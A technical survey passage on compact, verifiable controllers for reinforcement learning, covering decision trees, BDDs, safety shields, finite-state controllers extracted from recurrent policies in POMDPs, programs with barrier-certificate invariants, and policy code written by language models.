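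In nearly half the benchmarks, there is hardly anything to decide. One is the Israeli–Jalfon protocol, in which processes pass tokens around until only one token remains. This happens with probability 1 whichever process moves next, yet dtControl 2 used 1,317 nodes and dtNESt 719 to record Storm's choices. Another is the Pnueli–Zuck protocol, in which five processes compete for a shared resource. The property is that the first process eventually reaches a certain stage. One simple rule is enough for that, but dtControl 2's tree has 171,373 nodes.

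These results show that exact trees can consist almost entirely of irrelevant detail. They are weaker evidence that a difficult control task has a tiny solution. Many of the models are communication protocols, where the available actions change from state to state and the random fallback selects many of them. If a robot always has the same four moves available, a one-node tree would make it repeat one of them forever.

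Allowing a small loss can also remove the part of a controller that handles rare events. In a model of two stations sharing a communication line, the goal is to deliver all messages quickly. With an allowed loss of $10^{-6}$, the controller's tree has 5 nodes, including a branch for collisions between messages. With an allowed loss of 0.01, it has 3 nodes and no collision branch. The smaller tree is acceptable for average delivery time, but an engineer who cares about collisions would need to include them in the objective.

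Most of the reduction does not depend on the allowed loss. After applying its rules, the tool learned from less than 1% of the model's states on average. Without the rules about agency, acceptable actions and certain arrival, the trees were more than twice as large on average, even at zero loss.

### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram (BDD) is an older compact form that many model checkers use internally. It resembles a decision tree but tests one bit at a time, always in the same order, and stores identical parts only once. For a given order, each function has exactly one reduced diagram, so two policies are easy to compare.

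Binary decision diagrams (BDDs) test individual bits, which is a drawback when representing policies. Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, point out that a test such as "temperature ≤ 19" needs one node in a decision tree but at least five decisions in a BDD. The fixed variable order can also force a BDD to test variables that don't matter on a particular branch. And a BDD must specify an action even for states that never occur, but it has no built-in way to choose the action that makes the diagram smallest.

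Chakraborty and colleagues combine the two forms. They take the tests from a decision tree, put them in a fixed order, and merge identical parts as a BDD does. They then remove impossible branches, such as one that requires a temperature both below 19 and above 20. The table gives the number of tests for some of their 25 policies.

| Policy | States | BDD | Decision tree | Combined form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
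| 10rooms | 26,244 | 1,102 | 8,648 | 344 |
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 2,115 | 493 | 476 |
| Israeli–Jalfon, 10 processes | 1,013 | 415 | 645 | 453 |
| Pnueli–Zuck, 5 processes | 303,427 | 59,217 | 85,685 | 72,192 |

On average, the trees were 73% smaller than the BDDs, and the combined diagrams were 77% smaller. Merging helps most when the same decisions recur in different parts of a policy, as in 10rooms. But choosing a simpler policy can save far more than storing a complicated one efficiently. For the Pnueli–Zuck protocol, every representation of one policy needs tens of thousands of tests, yet a policy with a single node can replace it.

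### Trees for the actions a learner may take

Trees can also help when a learned policy stays a neural network. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses them to describe a shield, a component that limits the actions available to the agent at each step. The network chooses among the allowed actions, so the safety argument concerns the shield and doesn't require analyzing the network.

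The shield comes from an MDP of the safety-relevant part of the environment. For each action, a model checker computes the risk of a violation within $h$ steps:

$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\text{risk}(s',h-1),$$

where $\text{risk}(s',h-1)$ is the lowest risk that any policy could achieve from the next state. The shield allows every action whose risk is at or below a threshold. If all actions exceed it, the shield allows only the safest.

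A shield should leave the agent as much freedom as possible, so it can't use the trick that reduced the cruise controller to 3 nodes. Its tree has to record a set of actions for each state, which makes it larger. Rieder and colleagues therefore split the explanation into levels. A first tree classifies the state as safe, critical (only some actions are acceptable), dangerous (none are) or already unsafe. For a critical or dangerous state, a second tree then shows which actions the shield allows. If the user asks why it blocks an action, the tool lists likely runs from that action to a violation. The sizes for a simulated highway were:

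| Highway task | Entries in the shield | Single tree | First tree | Second trees, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45 |

The levels reduce how much someone has to read at once, but they may not reduce the total, because there can be many second trees. The small sizes also depend on tests that the researchers supplied by hand, such as one on the distance that would remain if the car accelerated.

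In a second environment, the agent crosses a frozen lake with holes and slips on 5% of its moves. Agents with a shield learned to reach the goal, while agents without one stayed near the start.

The shield's guarantee has limits. On the highway the threshold was zero, but a few crashes occurred during training in the hardest task because the MDP did not match the simulator exactly. On the lake the threshold was 7.5% for each action, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. If the agent instead keeps taking allowed risks, they add up, as they did over the corridor robot's repeated trips, and the total can be far above 7.5%.

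## Extracting a finite-state controller from a policy with memory

Nearly all the trees and grids described so far map the full current state to an action. Many robots cannot use such a policy because their sensors show only part of the state. A camera does not show what is behind a door, and two junctions may look the same. The standard model for such tasks is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which extends an MDP with a finite set $Z$ of observations and a function $O$, where $O(s)$ is the observation the agent receives in state $s$. Several states can produce the same observation, so a good policy often needs memory to use the history of observations and actions.

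### A controller with two memory nodes

Suppose a robot must pass two junctions that look identical to its camera. It should go straight at the first and turn at the second, and the wrong move at either causes a collision. The wheels slip on 10% of moves, and the robot then stays where it was without detecting the slip.

A policy without memory has to treat both junctions alike. If it goes straight with probability $p$ and otherwise turns, it gets past the first junction with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$, so it succeeds with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%.

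A finite-state controller with two internal states, or memory nodes, does much better. In node A it goes straight and switches to node B. In node B it turns and stays in node B. To check this controller, a model checker combines it with the POMDP into a Markov chain whose states are pairs of an environment state and a memory node. Let $\delta(a \mid n,z)$ be the probability that the controller chooses action $a$ in node $n$ after observation $z = O(s)$, and let $\eta(n' \mid n,z)$ be the probability that it moves to node $n'$. The chain's transition probabilities are

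$$P\big((s,n),(s',n')\big) = \eta(n' \mid n,z)\sum_a \delta(a \mid n,z)\,P(s,a,s').$$

For the two junctions, the model checker sees this chain:

| From | To |
|---|---|
| (first junction, A) | (second junction, B) with probability 0.9, (first junction, B) with probability 0.1 |
| (second junction, B) | goal with probability 0.9, same pair with probability 0.1 |
| (first junction, B) | collision with probability 0.9, same pair with probability 0.1 |

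In the pair (first junction, B), the robot has slipped, but the controller acts as if it had moved on, so the robot keeps trying to turn until it crashes. From (second junction, B), the robot keeps trying to turn until it reaches the goal. The probability of success from the start is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 90%, so the controller satisfies P≥0.85 [¬collision U goal] but not the same property with a bound of 0.95. More memory would not help, because the robot's observation is the same whether or not it slipped.

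Checking a given controller is much easier than finding one. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, note that the check takes polynomial time in the sizes of the POMDP and the controller. No algorithm can always decide whether a policy exists that keeps the probability of staying safe above a given threshold. They prove that if such a policy exists, some finite-state controller also exceeds the threshold. However, *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) points out that determining the minimum memory needed for an LTL property is also undecidable. Researchers therefore often train a neural network to find a good policy and then try to turn it into a controller they can check.

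### From a vector of numbers to a few nodes

The usual choice is a recurrent neural network, which stores its memory as a vector of real numbers called the hidden state. In the simplest version, the network updates the hidden state $h_t$ after each observation $x_t$ by

$$h_t = \sigma(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b),$$

where training sets the weights $W_x$, $W_h$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. LSTM and GRU networks are more elaborate versions that also learn what to keep and what to forget. The network computes its action from the hidden state. A checker can query a memoryless network once for each environment state, but it can't do so for every possible hidden state.

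Even so, the numbers in a network's hidden state may encode a finite set of states. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) tested this on tasks that automata describe. On two tasks for a simulated four-legged robot, a linear classifier could identify the automaton's current state from the network's hidden state with more than 99.5% accuracy. On a grid task that requires counting without a fixed limit, which no finite automaton can do, accuracy averaged 94% and varied much more.

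Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, developed a way to extract such a finite structure, called quantised bottleneck insertion. A bottleneck is a small network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. Here the middle layer has $B$ units, each of which rounds its value to −1, 0 or 1, so the layer can hold at most $3^B$ different codes. The method has four steps:

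1. Run the trained recurrent network and record its hidden states.
2. Train a bottleneck to reproduce these hidden states.
3. Insert the bottleneck into the network so that the memory passes through it at every step. If the network now plays worse, train it further to match the original action probabilities.
4. Run the modified network and record which code follows which after each observation. Each code becomes a memory node, and a standard algorithm merges nodes that behave identically.

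Koul and colleagues trained the bottlenecks with the same straight-through approximation as SYMPOL. For Atari games, they added another bottleneck that reduces the screen images to a finite set of observations.

In Pong, a bottleneck with 64 units could represent about $3 \times 10^{30}$ codes. The network used only 373, and merging reduced these to three nodes, one for each action, while the score stayed at a perfect 21. The next node depended only on the current observation, so this policy did not really use its memory. In Bowling, the extracted controller played a fixed sequence of moves regardless of what was on the screen.

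A narrower bottleneck can give a larger controller. In a test where the correct machine was known to have four states, Koul and colleagues recovered exactly that machine with a 16-unit bottleneck. When they used 8 units, they got a controller with 115 nodes and 96% accuracy, probably because the narrower code merged situations that the network had kept separate.

The method failed on Breakout, where the network scored 773 and the extracted controllers scored about 400. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue. This moment is so rare in the recorded games that the bottleneck did not learn to reproduce it, and the controller waited until time ran out. An extracted controller could miss a rare but dangerous situation in the same way. Koul and colleagues wanted to understand the policies and did not check temporal properties, so they had no automatic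 way to find such errors.

### Using a failed check to improve the policy

Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) added this check in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*. They extract a controller with a bottleneck, combine it with a known POMDP as in the junction example, and check the resulting chain with the model checker PRISM. If the check succeeds, the controller is ready to use. If it fails, PRISM identifies the critical pairs of memory node and environment state, and the next step is to decide whether the controller needs more memory or the network needs more training.

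It decides by measuring how random the controller's choices are at the critical pairs. If the controller chooses among $k$ actions with probabilities $\mu(a)$, the entropy of its choice is

$$H(\mu) = -\sum_a \mu(a)\log_k \mu(a),$$

which is 0 when it always takes the same action and 1 when all actions are equally likely. A high average suggests that the network is guessing in situations it has not learned, so it gets more training data. A low average suggests that the choices are definite but wrong, so the method increases $B$ to allow more nodes. The 2020 paper's outline states this rule the wrong way round, but its worked example follows the rule given here.

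In that example, the agent cannot tell three states apart and must reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. A one-node controller that always moves up succeeds with probability 1/3. Its entropy is zero, so the method adds a node. The new controller alternates between up and down and satisfies the property.

The entropy test can give the wrong answer, though. In the junction example, the best controller with one node goes straight half the time and turns half the time. Its entropy is 1, so the rule calls for more training, but the controller needs another memory node instead.

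To generate new training data, Carr and colleagues solve the easier problem in which the agent sees the full state. They run the resulting policy from the critical states and train the recurrent network to imitate its actions using only the observations. A policy that sees the full state never needs to act to gather information, so the network gets no examples of such behaviour.

The table compares some of the extracted controllers with the best result from two conventional POMDP solvers. For the navigation tasks, the values are probabilities of reaching a target without hitting fixed or moving obstacles. For the maze and grid tasks, they are expected costs of reaching a goal, so lower is better.

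| Task | States | Memory nodes | Extracted controller | Conventional solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation (4) | 256 | 8 | 0.92 in 160 s | 0.93 in 1,035 s |
| Navigation (20) | 160,000 | 9 | 0.98 in 8,173 s | Out of memory |
| Maze (5) | 23 | 3 | 13.29 in 160 s | 12.04 in 134 s |
| Grid (5) | 25 | 9 | 5.91 in 250 s | 5.42 in 2 s |

The abstract describes the results as within 2% of optimal, but the costs in the last two rows are about 10% and 9% higher than the solver's. The method is most useful when the POMDP is too large for a conventional solver.

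In *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021) extended the method to POMDPs with millions of states. They found that adding memory nodes raised the probability of satisfying the property, but with diminishing returns, and made checking take longer. They describe the method as sound but not complete, because it may never find a controller that passes.

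Chakraborty and colleagues object that extracting a controller from a recurrent network gives no formal guarantees, though model checking the extracted controller does. Their own method uses no recurrent network. It queries a planner for the action it would take after particular histories, builds a controller from the results, and checks it with Storm. If the check fails, the method searches the counterexample for a history after which the controller and the planner choose different actions, and uses that history to revise the controller. The method is guaranteed to end with a correct controller if the planner's policy is correct and needs only finite memory.

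### Two extraction methods in Lexpop

*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent tool, Lexpop. Lexpop trains the recurrent network by reinforcement learning in the POMDP itself, so the network needn't imitate an expert that sees the full state. It then records about a million steps of the trained policy, extracts a controller by one of two methods, and uses Storm to compute exactly how well the controller performs.

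Alergia, an algorithm from the 1990s, learns automata from recorded runs without using the network's hidden state. It arranges the runs in a tree, where runs that begin the same way share a branch. It then merges two points in the tree if a statistical test shows no significant difference in the policy's behavior from those points on. In the junction example, the policy behaves the same after one move straight as after one move straight and a failed turn, so Alergia merges these histories into node B. With enough data, it recovers the network's underlying finite controller, if the network has one. However, the user cannot easily control the size of the learned automaton.

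The alternative, called SIG, trains a new network to imitate the policy but restricts its memory to one of $N$ nodes, where the user chooses $N$. It represents the current node by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Picking a node at random would block the gradient, so during training SIG uses the approximation

$$y = \mathrm{softmax}\big((p+g)/\tau\big),$$

where $p$ contains a score for each node, $g$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and softmax turns the result into positive numbers that add up to 1. As training proceeds, SIG lowers the temperature $\tau$, which pushes $y$ towards a vector with a single 1. Afterwards it feeds every combination of memory node and observation into the network and records the probabilities of each action and each next node. The resulting table is the controller.

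Hudák and colleagues compared Lexpop with SAYNT, a leading solver that works directly from the model. Each method had about half an hour per task. The first three rows of the table show the probability of reaching a target, and the last two show reward, so higher is better in every row. The network's values come from simulation, while the controllers' values are exact.

| Task | States | SAYNT | Network | Alergia (nodes) | SIG (3 nodes) |
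|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 |
| Intercept | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 |
| Maze | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 |
| Rocks | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 |

Extraction reduced performance only slightly on the larger tasks. Lexpop did clearly worse than SAYNT on Rocks, mostly because of training: the network itself performed poorly, and SIG lost only about half a point more. The drone result also shows that a verified controller can still be unsafe. Storm's 58% success probability is exact for the model, but the drone still fails on 42% of runs.

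The node counts make these controllers look smaller than they are. A three-node controller for the evade task has a compact memory, but its rule for choosing actions may need up to 474,000 table entries, because the task has 158,000 observations.

### One controller for many possible environments

A proof about a single POMDP is of limited use if the engineer is unsure which POMDP describes the real environment. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, address this with hidden-model POMDPs. A hidden-model POMDP is a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but different transition probabilities or rewards. One of them is the true environment, and the agent is not told which. If $V_i(\pi)$ is the value of controller $\pi$ in environment $i$, its robust value is the worst of these:

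$$J(\pi) = \min_i V_i(\pi).$$

In their example, a robot must reach an exit while the wind pushes it south. An obstacle stands in one of three places, and the robot can detect only whether it is in its current row. Each controller designed for one obstacle position hits the obstacle at least once on average when the obstacle is in some other position. A robust controller with two memory nodes uses its observations to work out where the obstacle is, and has at most about a 2% risk of hitting it in all three environments. This strategy works because the obstacle's position is fixed for the whole run.

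For these problems, Hudák and colleagues alternate between training and extraction. After each extraction, the tool PAYNT finds the environment in which the controller does worst. Lexpop adds that environment to the training set and continues training the network. On one drone task, choosing the extra environments at random instead made training unstable and gave a much lower robust value.

The table compares Lexpop with RFPG, an earlier method by Galesloot and colleagues that adjusts the controller's probabilities directly by gradient ascent. Each method had an hour. The values are robust values averaged over repeated runs, and higher is better.

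| Task | Environments | States | RFPG | Alergia (nodes) | SIG (nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 6,000 | 86 | 299 | 290 (7.7) | 295 (2.8) |
| Obstacles | 12,000 | 380 | −205 | −226 (2.5) | −218 (2.9) |
| Avoid, large version | 7,056 | 45,000 | −228 | −173 (4.4) | −171 (8.8) |
| Drone | 3,200 | 44,000 | 0.01 | 0.59 (7.5) | 0.59 (10) |
| Moving obstacles | 400 | 262,000 | −2,114 | −159 (10.1) | −87 (5.2) |

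RFPG was better on the two small tasks, and Lexpop was far better on the large ones. RFPG computes its gradients over the whole state space, which took so long on the last two tasks that Hudák and colleagues had to limit its controllers to a single node. The large differences on those two tasks are therefore better evidence of how poorly RFPG scales than of how good its controllers would be with more time.

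Extraction was also harder than with a single environment, because the memory must track both the robot's situation and the environment it might be in. On the large avoid task, the policy network kept improving during training while the extracted controller fell further behind. To find out why, Hudák and colleagues replaced the imitating network's maximum of ten memory nodes with an ordinary continuous memory. It then performed about as well as the original policy, so the loss came from the limited memory.

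### The objection that discretisation grows exponentially

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the kind of extraction Carr and colleagues use is practical only for small networks. If a method rounds each number in the hidden state to one of a few levels, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the hidden state. Three levels and 32 numbers give about $2 \times 10^{15}$ combinations.

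Their alternative, RNN-ProVe, leaves the network as it is and estimates how often its memory would lead to a bad decision. The user picks a state, such as one next to an obstacle, and an action the agent should not take there. RNN-ProVe draws random hidden states and discards those that the policy could not have in that state, using a classifier trained on hidden states recorded during learning. It then runs the network on the rest and counts how many choose the bad action. To keep the sampling error within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, it needs

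$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples that pass the classifier. For an error of 2 percentage points and $\delta = 0.0005$, that is about 10,400. The classifier's own error adds to the margin.

Filtering the hidden states greatly changes the estimated violation rate. For a robot on a 4 × 4 grid, random hidden states without the filter gave a rate of 24%, while RNN-ProVe gave 1.4%, in line with an exact calculation. On an 8 × 8 grid, RNN-ProVe estimated about 13% in 0.02 seconds, while an exact calculation with the same classifier took 1,051 seconds. On a 16 × 16 grid, the exact method ran out of time after 45 minutes. RNN-ProVe estimated 0.8% with a margin of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to just over 3%.

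This guarantee is much weaker than a model checker's because it covers a single decision and measures the share of possible memories that lead to a bad action, not the probability of a collision. In the junction example, the controller can be in node A or node B at the first junction, and only node B leads to the wrong move. Counting both equally gives a violation rate of 50%, although the robot crashes on only 10% of runs. The rate can also be too low if a small part of the memory space causes the violations but comes up often. The proof also assumes that the classifier is as accurate on random hidden states as on its held-out test data, which may not be true. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that very rare violations require very large samples. However, their method needs no transition probabilities, and its result applies to the network the agent will actually use.

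The 2026 extraction results answer much of the objection. Hudák and colleagues accept that rounding each unit separately leads to exponential growth, and they designed SIG to avoid it. SIG needs $N$ units for $N$ nodes, however long the original hidden state is, and Alergia ignores the hidden state. Even with the older method, the number of possible codes is a poor guide to the controller's size, as the 373 codes used in Pong show. The number of different situations the policy has to remember matters more. When there are many, the controller must either grow or lose performance, as it did on the large avoid task. Larger controllers also take longer to check, up to six times as long with Alergia.

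None of these experiments tested very large memories. The LSTM layer in Lexpop has 32 units, and so does the largest recurrent layer on which Marzari and Marchesini tested RNN-ProVe. Extraction leads to a proof only when the engineer has a finite POMDP with known probabilities, or a finite set of such POMDPs that includes the true environment.

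## Short programs with provable invariants

A model checker can examine a finite-state controller because the environment and the memory both have finitely many states. Most robots move through continuous positions and speeds, and for them a short program that computes the action from a formula is another compact option. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, write such policies in a small language:

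$$P ::= \text{return } E \;\mid\; \text{if } \varphi \text{ then return } E \text{ else } P$$

Here $E$ is a polynomial in the state variables and $\varphi$ is a test of the form $E \le 0$. In the experiments, every returned formula is a linear control law, a weighted sum of the state variables. The program resembles a decision tree with formulas at its leaves and tests that can have curved boundaries.

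Because the program is short, a solver can often find an inductive invariant for it. An invariant covers every step the robot takes, whereas VESPA's cart-pole proofs covered only the steps that VESPA had computed.

### An interval the robot cannot leave

Suppose a robot drives down a corridor with a wall 1 metre to either side of the centre line, and let $x$ be its sideways distance from that line. At each step the controller shifts it by $u = -0.5x$, and the uneven floor adds a drift $d$ between −0.3 and 0.3. The next position is

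$$x' = x + u + d = 0.5x + d.$$

The interval from −0.8 to 0.8 is an inductive invariant. If $|x| \le 0.8$, then $|x'| \le 0.5 \cdot 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.7$, so a robot inside the interval is still inside it one step later. The same argument applies to every later step, so the robot never touches a wall.

Now suppose a checker works step by step from starting positions within 0.1 of the centre line. The largest distance it finds is 0.35 after one step, 0.475 after two and $0.6 - 0.5 \cdot 0.5^k$ after $k$. These values keep increasing towards 0.6 without reaching it, so each reachable set is larger than the last. The checker can confirm any finite number of steps, but it never finds a set that contains its own successors. Proving the property for all steps requires guessing a larger set and checking that a single step from anywhere in it stays inside it.

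Guessing the invariant is the hard part. The set of currently safe states is usually not an invariant. A pendulum leaning at 80° and falling fast has not yet hit the ground, but no controller can stop it from doing so. With several variables, the invariant also tends to have a curved boundary, so verifiers describe it by a function called a barrier certificate, which is zero or negative inside the invariant and positive in the unsafe states. In the corridor, $E(x) = x^2 - 0.64$ works.

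### From a network to a program with branches

Zhu and colleagues start from a trained network, which serves as the oracle, and a program template with blanks for the coefficients. Their main example is a pendulum that must stay upright. Its angle $\eta$ starts within 20° of vertical and its angular velocity $\omega$ starts at no more than 20° per second. The angle must never reach 90°, and the angular velocity must never reach 90° per second. The template is $\theta_1\eta + \theta_2\omega$.

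The search begins with both coefficients at zero. It changes them slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, runs the two resulting programs, and moves the coefficients towards the better one. A program scores well if its actions stay close to the network's, with a large penalty for every unsafe state. As in VIPER, the states come from the program's own runs. For the pendulum, the search found $-12.05\eta - 5.87\omega$, which pushes against both the pendulum's angle from upright and its angular velocity.

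A solver then looks for a polynomial $E$, usually of degree 4 at most, that meets three conditions:

- $E(s) > 0$ in every unsafe state.
- $E(s) \le 0$ in every starting state.
- $E(s') \le E(s)$ whenever the program can take the system from $s$ to $s'$.

The third condition is stricter than an invariant has to be. In the corridor, drift can carry the robot from 0 to 0.3, which raises $x^2 - 0.64$ even though the robot stays well inside the interval. But the average of any two solutions to these conditions is also a solution, so fast numerical methods can search for the coefficients.

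When the solver finds no invariant, it doesn't produce an unsafe run to use as a counterexample, because the program may be safe but need a more complicated $E$. Zhu and colleagues instead use a starting state that no proof yet covers. The algorithm first tries to find and verify a program for the whole starting region. If that fails, it halves the region around the uncovered state and tries again. When a proof succeeds, the program and its invariant become one branch, and the solver Z3 looks for a starting state outside all the invariants found so far.

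On the Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system with two variables $x$ and $y$, the first control law was $0.39x - 1.41y$. Its invariant missed the starting state (2.249, 2), so the algorithm found a second law, $0.88x - 2.34y$, whose invariant covered the remaining starting states. The finished program applies the first law inside the first invariant and the second law inside the second, and it aborts anywhere else. It never aborts from an allowed starting state, because each law keeps the system inside its own invariant. The search is not guaranteed to end, since the regions can keep shrinking.

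Zhu and colleagues also tried to train a linear program directly, without a network, on a pendulum with limited force. This failed despite many attempts at tuning, while imitating a network quickly gave a safe program. The result fits the idea behind VIPER that networks are easier to train, though Zhu and colleagues give no figures for the comparison.

### Guarding the network at run time

The program usually performs worse than the network, so Zhu and colleagues use it as a shield. At each step, the shield predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state is inside the invariant, the robot takes the network's action. Otherwise it takes the program's action, which the proof guarantees will keep the robot inside the invariant.

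In the corridor, the shield must allow for every possible drift, so it accepts an action only if $|x + u| \le 0.5$. Suppose the robot is at 0.6 and the network proposes no sideways movement. Drift could take the robot to 0.9, so the shield substitutes the program's −0.3, and the robot ends up between 0 and 0.6. This intervention wasn't strictly necessary, because the program could also have brought the robot back from 0.9. A larger invariant, such as the interval from −0.9 to 0.9, would let the shield accept more of the network's actions, including this one.

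Zhu and colleagues tested 15 simulated systems, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. The table shows six of them. The last column gives the average number of steps before the system settles, first for the network with its shield and then for the program alone.

| Task | Variables | Laws in program | Synthesis time | Failures without shield | Interventions | Extra running time | Steps to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
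| DC motor | 3 | 1 | 68 s | 0 | 0 | 2.0% | 12 / 12 |
| Pendulum, 23° limit | 2 | 3 | 1,107 s | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44 / 59 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 4 | 998 s | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681 / 1,913 |
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 4 | 609 s | 8 | 8 | 3.2% | 8 / 10 |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 1 | 1,217 s | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 39 / 55 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 1 | 618 s | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 694 / 1,135 |

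The shield prevented every failure. Eleven of the 15 programs consist of a single linear law, and none has more than four. The median overhead was about 5%. The program alone took longer to settle than the shielded network on every task, and nearly three times as long on cart-pole, which is the reason for keeping the network.

Some shields intervened far more often than the network would have failed without them. In the eight-car platoon, the network kept proposing unsafe actions after each correction, so the shield had to steer the cars through a series of states. In the oscillator, 74% of the interventions stopped an unsafe action, and the rest were unnecessary.

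The programs are short, but their tests can be hard to read. The first branch of the pendulum program tests a polynomial with 13 terms. A polynomial of degree 4 can have 15 terms in two variables and 4,845 in sixteen, and this growth limits how far the method scales. For the eight-car platoon, the solver took 173 seconds to find an invariant of degree 2 and 540 seconds for degree 4, and it found none of degree 8 within two hours. For the pendulum, degree 2 was too simple, and the solver found no invariant within the same limit. Degree 4 took 23 seconds. Degree 8 took about as long and cut the number of interventions by a quarter.

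A shield is also quicker to replace than a network. When Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, an existing network failed 77 times. They found a new shield in 581 seconds, while networks of that size took at least 1,500 seconds to train.

### Updating the shield during training

Zhu and colleagues build the shield after training, so it can't prevent accidents while the network is still learning. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, designed a system called REVEL to cover that period too. Its policy combines a network $f$, a program $g$ and an invariant $\phi$ of that program:

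$$h(s) = \begin{cases} f(s) & \text{if } P^{\#}(s,f(s)) \subseteq \phi \\ g(s) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $P^{\#}(s,a)$ contains every state that action $a$ could lead to in the worst case. REVEL begins with a safe program written by hand and then repeats three steps:

1. **Lift.** Train a network to imitate the current program.
2. **Update.** Improve the network by ordinary reinforcement learning while the program guards it. This needs no new proof, because safety depends only on $g$ and $\phi$, which stay fixed.
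3. **Project.** Find a new program that imitates the improved network as closely as possible and is still provably safe, together with its invariant.

The projection splits one region of the program in two with a plane and fits a separate linear law to the network's behaviour in each half. REVEL first proves that every law with coefficients in a small box is safe, then keeps the coefficients inside that box while fitting the law. After each adjustment, it computes a new box around the new law. The program can therefore change a lot over many adjustments, even though the verifier examines only a small neighbourhood each time and never examines the network.

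Updating the program matters because a fixed shield can limit the network's performance. In one task, where a robot has to get around an obstacle, the robot's path bent sharply where the fixed shield intervened, while REVEL's path was smooth. Anderson and colleagues also prove a bound on lost performance, which grows with the probability that the shield intervenes because the network learns nothing from actions it did not choose.

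The experiments compared REVEL on ten control tasks with DDPG, a standard learning algorithm that was penalized here for safety violations, and CPO, an algorithm for safe learning. DDPG and CPO each violated the safety property during training on eight of the tasks. On the pendulum, CPO averaged 9,906 violations per training run. REVEL performed about as well as DDPG or better on seven tasks. It beat CPO on four tasks and was slightly worse on two. It also beat a version of itself with a fixed shield on four tasks.

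Synthesizing shields can take much more computing time than training the network. In one driving task, training took 935 seconds and synthesis took 25,514, or about seven hours. Synthesis took an average of 87% of the computing time on eight of the tasks, but under 10% on the pendulum and cruise control tasks, where the safety properties are simple.

REVEL's definitions use inductive invariants, but its experiments prove a weaker guarantee. According to the paper's appendix, the guarantee for each task covers a fixed number of steps from any state in $\phi$. This suits training episodes of 100 or 200 steps, whereas Zhu and colleagues prove safety over an unlimited number of steps.

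### What the proof certifies

With either method, the proof covers the network and its shield together, and would still hold if the network's output were random. The program therefore only has to keep the system safe starting from any state in the invariant, and doesn't have to perform the task well, as a distilled tree must. This helps explain why a single linear law so often suffices.

One objection is that this moves the burden of proof from the network to the shield. The shield depends on the model of the environment both when the solver finds the invariant and whenever the shield predicts the next state. If the real floor can cause a drift of 0.6, the corridor robot can go from 0.8 to the wall in one step even though the program works as designed.

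The published models can contain such errors. Zhu and colleagues replace some nonlinear terms with polynomial approximations and model motion in steps of 0.01 seconds, which they acknowledge can be inaccurate for highly nonlinear systems. They propose bounding outside disturbances by fitting a normal distribution, but a normal distribution is unbounded, so any such bound holds only with some probability. Anderson and colleagues built a worst-case model of each task by hand and warn that users who misdescribe the environment or the safety property may feel "an unwarranted sense of security". Even with a correct model, the shield acts on sensor readings, and *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that a verified program can still act unsafely when the observed state is wrong.

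The shield still makes checking easier. A wrong model would also invalidate a multi-step proof about the network itself, so the shield is no worse in that respect. Other people can recheck a few inequalities instead of a network of hundreds of units, and engineers can test the model against the real robot without knowing how the network works.

More seriously, the invariant does not guarantee that the system reaches its goal. A shield that made a car brake forever would satisfy every proof described so far. Zhu and colleagues show in simulation, but do not prove, that their shielded networks settle.

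### Policy code written by language models

A language model can write a program like these without copying a trained network. Most work on this in 2025 and 2026 measures only how well the program performs. *Code to Control* (2026) searches for Python policies with the highest expected return, and *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) ranks programs by their average reward. *PolicyEvolve* (2025) writes policies for multi-player games and keeps those that win more than 60% of their matches.

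In *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes Python programs that decide how much a steel mill should flatten a slab on each pass through the rollers. Z3 proved that none of the 174 programs ever flattens the slab below its target thickness, flattens it by more than the limit for one pass, or requests a negative reduction. These proofs hold for every valid input, and so for every pass. However, they don't model how the steel responds, so they can't cover the limits on force and torque. The best program exceeded those limits 13 times in 81 test jobs, compared with 4 times for a simple program written by hand.

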